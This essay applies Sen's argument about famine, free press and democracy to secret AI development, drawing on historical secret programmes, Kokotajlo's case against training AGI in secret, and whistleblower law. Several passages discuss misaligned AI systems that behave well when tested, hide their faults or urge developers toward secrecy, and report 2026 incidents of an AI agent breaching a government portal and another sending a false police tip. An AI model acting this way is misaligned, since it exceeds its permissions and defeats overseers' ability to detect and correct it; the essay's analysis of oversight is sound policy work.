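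Ignorance is not a good explanation for the British government's response after mid-July. The Viceroy was urgently demanding imports, and Leo Amery, the Secretary of State for India, took the case to the war cabinet on 31 July. The cabinet blamed hoarding and offered no more than 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley. On 24 September it refused to divert ships for grain before the next Indian harvest. Although Britain was a democracy, the people who were dying could not vote in its elections.

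Wartime secrecy made the famine worse. A cyclone struck the district of Midnapur on 16 October 1942, and the authorities withheld the scale of the damage until January because the details would have helped the Japanese. Sen, in Hamilton's account, blames severe restrictions on the Indian press and the voluntary silence of British-owned papers. Ó Gráda gives a more mixed account, in which the government never banned reports of the famine. In August 1943 the Calcutta *Statesman* began printing photographs that made headlines around the world, though its editors had repeated the official line for months before that. In October they wrote that censorship seemed to have kept the British public unaware of the famine until about two weeks earlier.

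Publishing bad news also did harm. The minister's estimate in February pushed up the price of rice, and a Communist newspaper complained that it had encouraged hoarding. Officials could reasonably worry about panic. But once they had given false reassurance, they found it hard to win back trust. In January 1944 the *Statesman*'s editors wrote that "Government cannot have it both ways", because if officials had hidden the truth to prevent panic, nobody had reason to believe them any longer.

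### How information failed in China

China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). Sen uses a figure of nearly 30 million, and stresses that the government kept its disastrous policies in place for three years while no opposition party or free newspaper could attack them. Hamilton writes that no collective farm wanted to admit it had failed and local officials competed for credit in Beijing, so the authorities came to believe they had 100 million tons more grain than they did. Mao recognized, much too late, that without democracy "there can be no communication between top and bottom."

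Meng and colleagues show that the countryside as a whole had enough to eat. They estimate that about 804 calories a day each would have prevented mass death, and rural people had 2,329 on average after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest. People starved because the state took far too much from some places. It fixed each region's grain quota in advance, usually from harvest figures at least two years old, and couldn't easily change it when a harvest failed.

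Their worked example has two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. Harvests fall by a fifth one year in five. The government sets fixed quotas that would leave everyone with the same amount on average.

| | Normal harvest | Bad harvest | Quota | Left in a normal year | Left in a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 250 | 200 | 106 | 144 | 94 |
| Region B | 170 | 136 | 29 | 141 | 107 |

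In a bad year, the hypothetical country grows 336 tons of food and needs only 300, but region A goes hungry even though it grew far more than region B. In the real data, too, death rates were higher where the land produced more food per person, but only during the famine. Meng and colleagues estimate that inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the deaths.

This supports Sen in part. Millions died because information moved slowly, but some of the delay came from poor roads, missing telephone lines and too few officials, which a free press wouldn't have fixed. Politics made the delays much worse. The purges of 1957 removed statisticians, and Mao cut the top committee's meetings from twice a week to six a year. Fixed quotas even made some sense, because local leaders had reasons to report figures that were too high or too low, and with fixed quotas the government didn't have to rely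 on their reports.

One warning did reach China's leaders in July 1959, before the state collected that autumn's grain, when the defence minister Peng Dehuai told them that he feared a famine. They didn't believe him. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, when a large proportion of the victims had already died. Better reporting from below wouldn't have been enough, because nobody could make Mao listen.

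### Newspapers and relief in India

Bengal and China differed from democratic India in many ways besides their press, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of newspapers. Besley and Burgess come closer by comparing sixteen Indian states between 1958 and 1992. All sixteen had elections, but some had far more newspaper readers than others. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median newspaper circulation distributed 1 percent more public food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28 percent more. State governments also distributed about 15 percent more food in election years and the years before them, as one would expect if politicians were responding to incentives. A state's income made no measurable difference.

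Besley and Burgess found that newspapers in English and Hindi had no detectable effect. The effect came from papers in other languages, which are mostly regional, carry more local news, and have more readers who depend on state relief. This is a good answer to the objection that states with many newspapers might simply have been better educated or better organized. The study measures food and money, not lives saved, but it is the best evidence here that publicity changes what governments do.

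### Famines under elected governments

In *Development as Freedom*, Sen wrote that no famine had ever taken place in a functioning democracy. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) counters with Kenya, which had avoided famine since independence without being a democracy. But Sen's claim is that democracy is enough to prevent famine, not that it is necessary.

Malawi's 2002 famine is a harder case for Sen's argument. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) describes a country with fair elections, a fairly free press and a government that admitted the problem. Officials asked foreign donors for food in August 2001, and one politician worried aloud about the coming election, but thousands of people still died. Ten years earlier, under a dictator, a harvest failure twice as severe had caused no famine, because donors sent almost five times as much cereal aid. In 2002 donors distrusted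 the corrupt government and held back money. They had also advised it to sell part of its grain reserve, and corrupt deals helped empty the rest.

Elections weren't enough to prevent famine in Malawi. On one reading, the government had the information and the incentive to prevent it but lacked the means, and the donors who had the means didn't answer to Malawian voters. Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* puts more of the blame on officials who hoarded grain until ordinary people couldn't afford it, and treats the famine as a failure of accountability.

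Alex de Waal, who studies famine at Tufts University, has criticized Sen but partly agrees with him. In *Social-Contract and Deterring Famine* (1996) he argued that Sen's claim held only in India, where freedom from famine had become a right and a government's legitimacy depended on upholding it. He later called this kind of arrangement an "anti-famine political contract," and in *Democratic Political Process and the Fight Against Famine* (2000) he concluded that democratic institutions work against famine only if political coalitions use them for that purpose.

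De Waal's 2025 analysis for the World Peace Foundation supports Sen more strongly. He plotted famines against scores for freedom of expression and found that most of them, especially the biggest, happened where people couldn't speak freely. The exceptions were mostly smaller famines, famines in states too weak to act, or famines that hit minorities with little political influence. A plot like this can't prove that censorship caused the deaths, since countries without free speech are often also poor or at war. But the exceptions fit Sen's theory, because in those cases the government either couldn't help or had little to lose by not helping.

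Democracies also tolerate chronic hunger. India has had no famine on Bengal's scale since independence, but very large numbers of its people have remained badly fed. Sen accepts this, and calls famine the easiest case for his argument. A famine is sudden and clearly somebody's fault, and a government that tries seriously can prevent it. Chronic malnutrition is slow, so no single event prompts newspapers to demand that a minister resign.

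### Where the argument carries over to AI

Sen's essay is about governments and famine. The application to AI from this point on is an extension of his argument, and neither he nor the famine researchers make it in these works. (Andrew Critch did argue, about AI itself, that outsiders who see evidence of danger can help to respond to it.) The protective argument needs five things to be true:

1. People close to the trouble can see it early.
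2. Without free reporting, the news doesn't reach those in charge.
3. Without criticism and elections, those in charge can ignore the news at no cost to themselves.
4. When they finally act, they can still prevent the worst.
5. Publishing the news does little harm of its own.

The analogy is closest in how bad news fails to reach the top. Staff on a secret project would have reasons to play down a disappointing safety test, much as collective farms had reasons to hide a bad harvest, and compartmentalization would stop colleagues from comparing notes. If a warning has to pass through four levels of management, and each passes it on 70 percent of the time, it reaches the top only 24 percent of the time. Adding an independent channel, such as a newspaper or an outside inspector, with a 50 percent chance of delivering the same warning raises the chance that it arrives to 62 percent. However,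 a project with a few hundred researchers could have fewer levels than the Chinese state, and one whose director talks to the engineers every day might not have this problem at all. The calculation also supports independence more than publicity, because it works just as well for an inspector with a security clearance.

Famine and AI are less alike in the incentives they give leaders. Rulers survive famines, but the leaders of an AI project would die too if a superintelligence killed everyone. A defender of secrecy can fairly say that this gives them a stronger motive for care than any election. But the motive works only on people who believe in the danger, and Mao's colleagues didn't believe Peng. It also gives leaders no reason to avoid smaller harms that fall on other people, such as spying on citizens or concealing an accident, just as rulers who never starve have no such reason to prevent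 famine. Many of the people at risk would be foreigners with no vote in American elections, as the people of Bengal had no vote in British ones.

The analogy between famine and AI has a serious weakness, because a dangerous AI system may be harder to recognize. Hungry people know that they are hungry, and a newspaper can photograph them. A misaligned AI system might behave perfectly until it had the power to do harm, so neither the public nor the engineers would see a fault to object to. Outside specialists might still notice a flaw in a published test that the staff had missed. The Indian result about regional newspapers offers some support for this, because the readers who mattered were those closest to the problem. For AI, those would be independent researchers more than the general public.

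Sen's argument also assumes that a government can correct its mistakes. Famines develop over months, so a government can notice its mistake and send food, and voters can punish one that doesn't. Voters could not do this after an extinction, so elections could affect a project's leaders only if there were warnings or near misses and voters heard about them. Sen does allow for criticism in advance. *Democracies and Famines* summarizes his point in *Development as Freedom* that openness lets citizens learn what a government is doing before it is too late to change course. But if an intelligence explosion changed the situation every week, as Aschenbrenner expects, public debate might start too late to affect the important decisions. This objection to Sen's argument has much less force in the years before such an explosion.

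A willing government also might not be able to fix the problem. Sen can say that famines are easy to prevent, but nobody can say that about misalignment. Even under public pressure, a project might end up like Malawi's government, which wanted to prevent a disaster and couldn't. Public pressure could still persuade a government to stop, which wouldn't require solving misalignment, though stopping would have its own drawbacks if a rival carried on.

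Publication can also do harm, as the rise in Bengal's rice prices showed. With AI, publishing a security flaw would do far more harm than publishing a bad safety result, because an attacker might use the flaw before the project could repair it.

Sen's argument about the constructive value of liberty applies to AI without most of these difficulties. Technical expertise alone can't settle how much risk to accept for faster medical progress, or whether to race China at all. If Sen is right that people form their priorities by arguing about them, a secret project can't consult the public's priorities on these questions, because the public won't have formed them. This would be a loss even if the project made no errors. Someone who expects extinction without such a project might accept that loss, but should still weigh it against the project's benefits.

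### The appeal to wartime emergency

A defender of secrecy can grant Sen's claims about famine and reply that advanced AI is more like a war. Reporting on a famine has never caused one, but a leak could cause an AI catastrophe. Democracies have always kept military secrets. Nobody thinks British newspapers should have printed the date of the Normandy landings, and the press regained its freedom after the war. On this view, a few years of secrecy, with cleared officials and members of Congress providing the criticism, is a small sacrifice to avoid an irreversible disaster.

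This is a strong reply, and it is decisive for some information. Suppose a secret project has a 20 percent risk of a fatal error that its staff would miss, and outsiders who could read its safety results would catch a quarter of such errors. Publishing the results would then remove 5 percentage points of risk. If publication also added 2 points by helping rivals, it would still reduce the total risk by 3 points. Publishing the training methods as well might catch a few more errors but add 10 points, which would increase the total risk. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an emergency doesn't justify secrecy in general.

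Bengal shows how easily a government can use war to justify secrecy that has little military value. Details of storm damage on an exposed coast might well have helped the Japanese navy, but it is much harder to see how Japan would have gained from British voters knowing that Bengalis were starving. Ó Gráda suggests extending Sen's hypothesis to democracies at war. The reason applies to any emergency, because the government has the best excuse for silence when its mistakes kill the most people.

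The comparison with the Second World War also assumes that the emergency will end. Everyone could see when Germany and Japan had surrendered. The AI transition may have no such clear end, and the people running the project would judge whether the danger had passed. India faced a similar situation in the mid-1970s, when its government declared an emergency and suppressed political and civil rights. Sen recalls that it then called an election, and that voters, who were among the poorest in the world, firmly rejected what it had done. They could do so because they knew which rights they had lost and who had taken them.

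## How errors are found and missed in secret technical programmes

Most of the errors that could ruin a secret AI project would be technical. Voters who can punish a government for letting people starve can't check its calculations, so someone close to the work would have to catch these errors. Secret programmes have done this before, sometimes very well, so their history is more direct evidence about such a project than the history of famine is.

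### Four steps from a mistake to its correction

An organization puts a mistake right only if four things happen in turn:

1. Someone notices that something is wrong.
2. That person can tell someone who understands what it means.
3. The warning reaches someone with the power to act.
4. The person with that power has a reason to use it.

Fewer people look at secret work, so fewer can notice a fault. Compartmentalization makes this worse, because someone who knows only one task may not recognize a danger that arises from combining two. It also hinders reporting, since the rules may forbid someone who notices a fault to talk to the one expert who would understand it. Warnings may reach the director of a small secret project quickly, but if the director won't act on them, employees can't go to a newspaper. Leaders also have one less reason to act when the public can't embarrass them.

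Suppose a programme has a 90 percent chance of getting through each of the first three steps, but its leaders act on only 20 percent of the warnings that reach them. It will correct about 15 percent of its mistakes (0.9³ × 0.2). If it hires so many reviewers that somebody always notices a mistake, the figure rises to only 16 percent. If its leaders instead act on half the warnings, it rises to 36 percent. Adding reviewers, which critics of secrecy often recommend, therefore achieves little when leaders ignore most warnings.

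### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project's plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the explosive isotope uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, recalls that senior staff there knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the workers under them knew even less. The Army wanted to keep it that way. When the plant kept getting its purity measurements wrong, the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted, against the Army's policy, on going to see for himself. He saw workers wheeling along a large bottle of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and until he asked about an explosion, it had not occurred to them that the material might explode.

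The Army had thought about safety. It knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed and that the plant would never have that much. It didn't know that water slows neutrons down and makes them far more effective at causing fission, so that perhaps a hundredth of the amount, in solution, could start a reaction that would kill the people nearby. The physicists at Los Alamos knew this, but they didn't know how Oak Ridge stored its material. Neither group could see the danger until someone from one of them visited the other's building, and Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge for a different reason.

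The Army first said that the visit proved it right, because the workers were now upset. But the problem was fixed quickly. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had two groups calculate safe quantities and sent Feynman to Oak Ridge with the results. Feynman found that the danger was greater than Segrè had reported, because workers had also stacked boxes on the other side of a wall from a pile Segrè had seen. The colonel in charge wanted him to give the staff rules without the physics. Feynman answered that the staff couldn't follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would accept no responsibility for the plant's safety unless they were told the physics. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. Oak Ridge's engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations, and redesigned the plant.

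Feynman, who liked a good story, told this one about thirty years later, so "the plant would have blown up" may be an exaggeration; a deadly burst of radiation is more likely. The story is still strong evidence against compartmentalization, but much weaker evidence against keeping the project secret from the public, because one visitor with the right clearance was enough to find the danger.

Feynman also describes how technicians at Los Alamos worked faster once they learned what their calculations were for. They had been punching numbers into cards without knowing why, and had solved three problems in nine months. After they learned the purpose, they solved nine in three months, nine times the rate. Some of the gain came from a new way of running several problems at once, and from Feynman taking over the group from a leader who had lost interest in supervising it. But the technicians invented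 some of the improvements themselves, which they could hardly have done without knowing what the work was for.

### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new hydrogen bomb design at Bikini Atoll. The planners expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers had underestimated how much the fuel would add to the explosion. The fuel was lithium deuteride in which only 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6. Fallout reached three nearby atolls and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation.

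*Castle Bravo*, an official history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), shows that the secret laboratory's miscalculation does not fully explain the harm to other people. The designers had given the test's leaders an upper limit on the yield for safety planning, and the actual yield of 15 megatons was within it. William Ogle, one of those leaders, had kept aircraft farther away in case the yield was even larger, which may have saved their crews. The expected yield would also have contaminated the atolls, because the height and shape of such a cloud don't depend much on the size of the explosion.

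The mistake that hurt the islanders was about fallout. The planners evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll before a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, but very little fallout appeared, since most of the debris seemed to have gone into the upper atmosphere. With a smaller budget for 1954, they decided they could probably manage without evacuating anyone. Bravo's debris came down much sooner than they expected. Outside scientists might have warned them against relying on one lucky result, but there had been only one explosion of that size, and nobody outside had better data.

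Secrecy did more obvious harm after the test. On 31 March Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the nuclear programme, told the press that the wind had shifted from its predicted course. Within two weeks the test's commanders had told AEC headquarters that the forecast was essentially right, and the weather officers had complained in writing about being blamed. Kunkle and Ristvet think Strauss may have relied on bad information rather than invented the story. Either way, insiders corrected the error among themselves, but the story Strauss gave the public became perhaps the most durable legend about the test.

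The public also questioned whether the tests should take place at all. The planners were not asking this and worked instead on making tests safer, for example by exploding devices on barges to reduce local fallout. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* credits the outcry over Bravo with contributing to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

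### Known faults at Chernobyl

Soviet engineers knew about a design fault in the Chernobyl reactor three years before it exploded in April 1986. Operators shut down a reactor by inserting control rods that absorb neutrons. In this design, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod, with water beneath it when the rod was fully raised. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced the water, which absorbs neutrons better than graphite does, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. Under some conditions, pressing the emergency stop could destroy the reactor.

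According to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the effect in 1983. The reactor's chief designer told the other plants about it and promised to change the design, but made no changes, and the plants didn't adopt the precautions he recommended. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, but they arose at Chernobyl in almost every detail.

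The warning about the rod fault reached the person who could fix it, but he lacked a sufficient reason to act, and the Soviet Union had no independent regulator to give him one. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had also revealed related weaknesses, but Chernobyl's staff never learned its nature or causes because the organizations that ran the plants didn't share such information. The staff also thought the rule about keeping a minimum number of rods in the core was there to spread the power evenly. Nobody had made clear to them that breaking it made the whole reactor unstable.

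The IAEA's advisers blame Chernobyl on poor communication and a weak "safety culture" much more than on secrecy laws, and they still think the operators acted badly. An industry can fail to share warnings even if it classifies nothing, so Chernobyl is less direct evidence about the effects of secrecy than its reputation suggests. But the advisers also conclude that a proper independent review would surely have exposed the design faults.

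The aftermath of the accident is better evidence for openness. In Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts put nearly all the blame on the operators and didn't mention the rods. The IAEA's advisers repeated that account in their first report. But the Soviet experts had also handed over data, and some foreign analysts couldn't reproduce the power surge without an additional cause. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the rods contributed, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. Outsiders were able to identify the omitted cause from partial evidence because the explosion had given them data and a reason to look.

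### Experiments on people

From 1944 to 1975 the American government conducted several thousand radiation experiments on people. Most of them advanced medicine and probably harmed nobody, according to the Department of Energy's summary of an official inquiry, but some were unethical. In the 1940s, for instance, doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium.

The people in charge of the human radiation experiments knew about them, and the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* (1995) mostly explains why they were kept secret. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission decided to keep the wartime experiments secret because it feared bad publicity and lawsuits, even where nobody had cited national security, while telling the public that only national security justified secrecy. It also had rules requiring officials to protect the government's "prestige".

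Some people at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) saw the ethical problem, and in 1947 its medical advisers made informed consent a condition for declassifying an experiment. This rule could have stopped the abuse, but hardly anyone in the AEC's own research community received it, and officials evidently used it as grounds for keeping some experiments secret.

A defender of secrecy can point out that after about 1950 the government rarely classified the existence of human radiation research, and that doctors published some of it in medical journals. But the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments accepts that public information can still be too obscure for citizens to find, so publication wasn't enough to produce scrutiny. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) opens with the committee's judgment that the physical harm was probably smaller than the damage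 from secrecy and later dishonesty. That may be true of these experiments, but not of a technology whose failure could kill everyone.

### Secret programmes that caught their mistakes

The Manhattan Project once had to decide whether its work might end the world, and it got the answer right. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear reaction in the atmosphere itself, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*, recount. Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the problem with his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe went through Teller's calculations and found unjustified assumptions in them. Teller and two colleagues later did the sums more thoroughly. Their 1946 report concluded that the air would always lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. With very pessimistic assumptions, however, the losses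 were only about 1.6 times the gains, which the three called the "only disquieting feature", in a passage quoted by Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

The report stayed secret until 1973, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Bethe (1946) discussed the worry publicly, but three bombs had already exploded by then, so nobody outside the project could have checked the reasoning in time.

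Of the cases here, this one best supports a secret AI project. Teller noticed the possible danger and could take it to a leading expert on fusion, who could reach the director, and everyone involved had the strongest possible reason to care. But the problem also suited a small group unusually well. The physicists could settle it on paper using well-tested laws, whereas nobody can yet calculate from an AI system's training what goals it will end up with.

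Los Alamos was also an argumentative place. Feynman repeatedly told meetings of the whole staff that the laboratory kept its secrets in cabinets with useless locks, and picked the locks to prove it, until the laboratory bought better cabinets. The weapons programme also brought in outsiders. Two months before the big test of 1952, its scientific leaders met specialists from the Scripps oceanographic institute and Harvard to ask whether the explosion could cause an undersea landslide and a tsunami. The Scripps scientists said they could by no means rule out a destructive wave. Those at the meeting thought the chance was too small to justify changing the test much, but recommended precautions. Others studied whether dust from the explosion might cool the whole Earth. The test caused neither a tsunami nor global cooling.

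Cleared advisers could also oppose the programme itself. In October 1949 the AEC's scientific advisory committee recommended against a crash effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned the weapon on moral grounds. The committee's objections reached President Truman, who overruled it three months later, but most Americans didn't hear the arguments until he had decided.

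From 1952 the United States had a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, whose designers competed with those at Los Alamos. Rival experts with clearances have both the knowledge and the motive to find each other's mistakes, and they can do so without informing the public. This is a good defence of secrecy, but it weakens the case for centralization. If the government merged all AI companies into one project, it would have to set up a competing team inside it to get the same benefit.

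### A biased sample

People who distrust secrecy tend to cite cases that ended badly, or nearly did. If secret and open programmes each missed a tenth of their serious errors, anyone who searched only the secret ones would still find plenty of examples. Open programmes also fail. In January 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. NASA was a civilian agency that worked largely in public, and its managers had known about problems with the seals for years. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against going ahead.

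The sample is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out mistakes that are still classified. Historians can study a secret programme's mistakes only after someone releases the records, which took decades in most of these cases. The cases are therefore good evidence of how secrecy can stop a correction, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### A few dozen people

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025) is mostly about the first of the four steps. He expects whoever builds AGI to hide it for months while using it to build even more powerful systems. The developers would fear that disclosure would cause a public backlash, spur rivals to move faster or lead the government to shut them down. Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the systems were aligned. A similarly small group of executives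 and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one could leak.

Kokotajlo thinks the likeliest result is a superhuman system that is misaligned but that its developers believe to be aligned. Some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. He expects at least a few of these in a hurried and largely automated project, and one could be enough to cause this result. He compares such a project with SpaceX, whose engineers have the laws of physics, detailed simulations and decades of measurements, but whose new rocket still blew up on its test flights. Each time, the engineers found the problem and tried again. AI developers have no comparable laws and may not get another try.

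He thinks openness would bring between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. To see when that would matter, suppose that each person who examines a system has an independent 1 percent chance of noticing a particular fault, and that leaders act on half of the warnings.

| People looking | Chance that someone notices | Chance that the project corrects the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 13% |
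| 300 | 95% | 48% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

In this model, a tenfold increase in reviewers greatly raises the chance of noticing the fault, but a further tenfold increase adds almost nothing. Assuming that reviewers notice faults independently is optimistic. If there is a 40 percent chance that existing methods cannot detect the fault, no number of reviewers will raise the chance of noticing it above 60 percent. A system that hides its faults may have faults of this kind. More researchers might also invent better methods, which may be the bigger benefit, but the model leaves this out.

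Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad because it would intensify a race that someone would win by cutting corners. He changed his mind partly because he now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not anyone announces progress, and that China's government will find out what is happening even if the American public doesn't. He had also assumed the choice was between publishing the weights and publishing nothing, but a project could guard its weights and still let outsiders examine its safety case. And he had hoped to prevent a seizure of power by making sure good people got to AGI first, but he now thinks even they would be tempted to abuse it. He says he isn't confident in any of this.

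His claim about racing is the weakest of these reasons. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 suggest that companies don't always go as fast as they can, so news about a rival might still speed them up. His point about China is better supported, since the Soviet government learned more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

### Objections from his readers

Readers who replied to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on an online forum objected that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so they would learn more from disclosure. Rivals could see which research works and find it easier to attract investors. A related worry is that a careful company may help a reckless one by explaining its work. One reader estimated a 2 to 20 percent chance that public pressure would do more harm than good to spending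 on safety.

Another reader answered that a rule binding every company should be judged by its effect on all of them. The important question is then whether a company with a smaller lead spends less on safety. This reader also thought that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is going on, while the public doesn't and, without credible sources, can dismiss the news as hype. If so, secrecy mostly keeps information from the people who might demand more caution. But it may also keep useful details from competitors, who can gain a lot from learning which of several approaches has worked.

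One objector argued that openness wouldn't prevent the concentration of power, because whoever chose a superintelligence's goals would hold the power, and the President could take over if the developers went public. Even if this is right, it doesn't weaken the argument about finding misalignment, since more people could still examine the system whoever controlled it. Another reader strengthened Kokotajlo's case by pointing out that a misaligned system would benefit from secrecy. It could encourage its developers to keep it hidden and help them get out of any earlier promise to be open.

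### What happened in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). For about three months, the people responsible for the portal couldn't investigate the breach or repair whatever had let the agent in. The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it, and the two problems would need different remedies. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

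OpenAI is a private company, so this delay is not evidence about classified projects in particular. A government project would have officials to receive such a warning, but they might not want to tell a foreign government that a secret American system had broken into its computers.

Anthropic had a similar delay over a much smaller incident. In July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). The police objected that the company took two months to detect and report it. They had already marked the tip as spam, so their sorting system worked even though they didn't know an AI had sent it. The case is better evidence of poor monitoring than of harmful secrecy, because a company can't disclose what it hasn't noticed. It also suggests that a project may be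 slow to notice what its own systems are doing even when it has good reason to look.

The HAWK signature scheme is a test case for open review. HAWK was a method of signing digital documents, designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and a candidate to become an American standard. It had survived two years of public review by experts when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of its keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

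Because the scheme was published, outsiders could attack it before anyone depended on it, and once they succeeded, the correction took a day. But the scheme had been public for two years before they found the weakness, so a design isn't safe just because experts have been free to criticize it. The case also gives defenders of secrecy some support, since a closed project with the world's best AI might find more of its own mistakes than thousands of outsiders with weaker tools.

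Internal review in a secret programme would work better for cryptography than for alignment, because other experts can check a proposed attack on a signature scheme, whereas nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is aligned. A closed project would also have to rely on its own AI to examine its own AI, and if one system had learned to hide its faults, a reviewer trained in the same way might hide them too. A competing developer's model would be a more independent reviewer, but if the government had merged every project into one, no domestic competitor would be left to provide one.

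## Whistleblowing under security clearance

If a project's leaders can misread their own tests, employees who disagree with them matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer evaluates a new AI model that behaves well in nearly every test, and her managers conclude that it is aligned. She thinks it behaves well only when it can tell that it is being tested, and that the few odd results her managers dismiss as noise come from tests it failed to recognize. Her manager has heard her out and disagrees, and the next training run starts in a month. She may be wrong, but her chance of getting a second opinion, and of keeping her job afterwards, depends largely on who employs her.

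### At a private company

In 2024 the law would have done little for an AI company employee who wanted to warn about the technology's risks. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage. In June 2024 he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that whistleblower laws mostly protected people who reported illegal acts, while the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns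 with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

California met part of this demand in September 2025 with a law called SB 53. It lets the engineer report her concern to her superiors, the state's attorney general or a federal authority. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, but she doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. The largest developers must also give her an anonymous internal channel for reports, update her every month on their response, and share these reports with their directors every quarter.

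Her case fits the law, but with some difficulty. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading its developer's control, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. She would have to estimate the casualties of something that has never happened, which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns may deter people from reporting. This protection also covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator probably qualifies, but a colleague who helped train the model may not, and a contractor who ran the same tests generally doesn't. Any employee may report an actual violation, such as a misleading public statement about the model's risks, but an honest misreading of a test might not count as one.

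If the company dismisses her, she can sue. Once she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. The damages could be large, but the state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation. That is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold for a "large" developer.

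The weakest part of SB 53 is what happens after a whistleblower reports a risk. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The whistleblower could convince an official who has no power to delay the training run. The law also doesn't protect her if she takes the story to a newspaper.

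She would be better protected in the company's Paris office. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects employees, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of EU law, as well as relatives who might face retaliation as a result. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. If her employer harms her after a report, a court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise, and she cannot waive these rights by contract.

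The directive also protects her if she goes public after the authorities take no appropriate action within three months (six in some cases), or at once if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable system would arguably qualify. She would find it harder to show a breach, because the directive covers unlawful acts and acts that defeat the purpose of EU rules, but not danger alone. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a badly misjudged test could be a breach.

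She could report anonymously to the EU's AI Office and answer its follow-up questions through a secure inbox. She could also do this from California, but she would get no EU protection against retaliation, according to *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), a commentary by AIWI, a group that helps AI whistleblowers.

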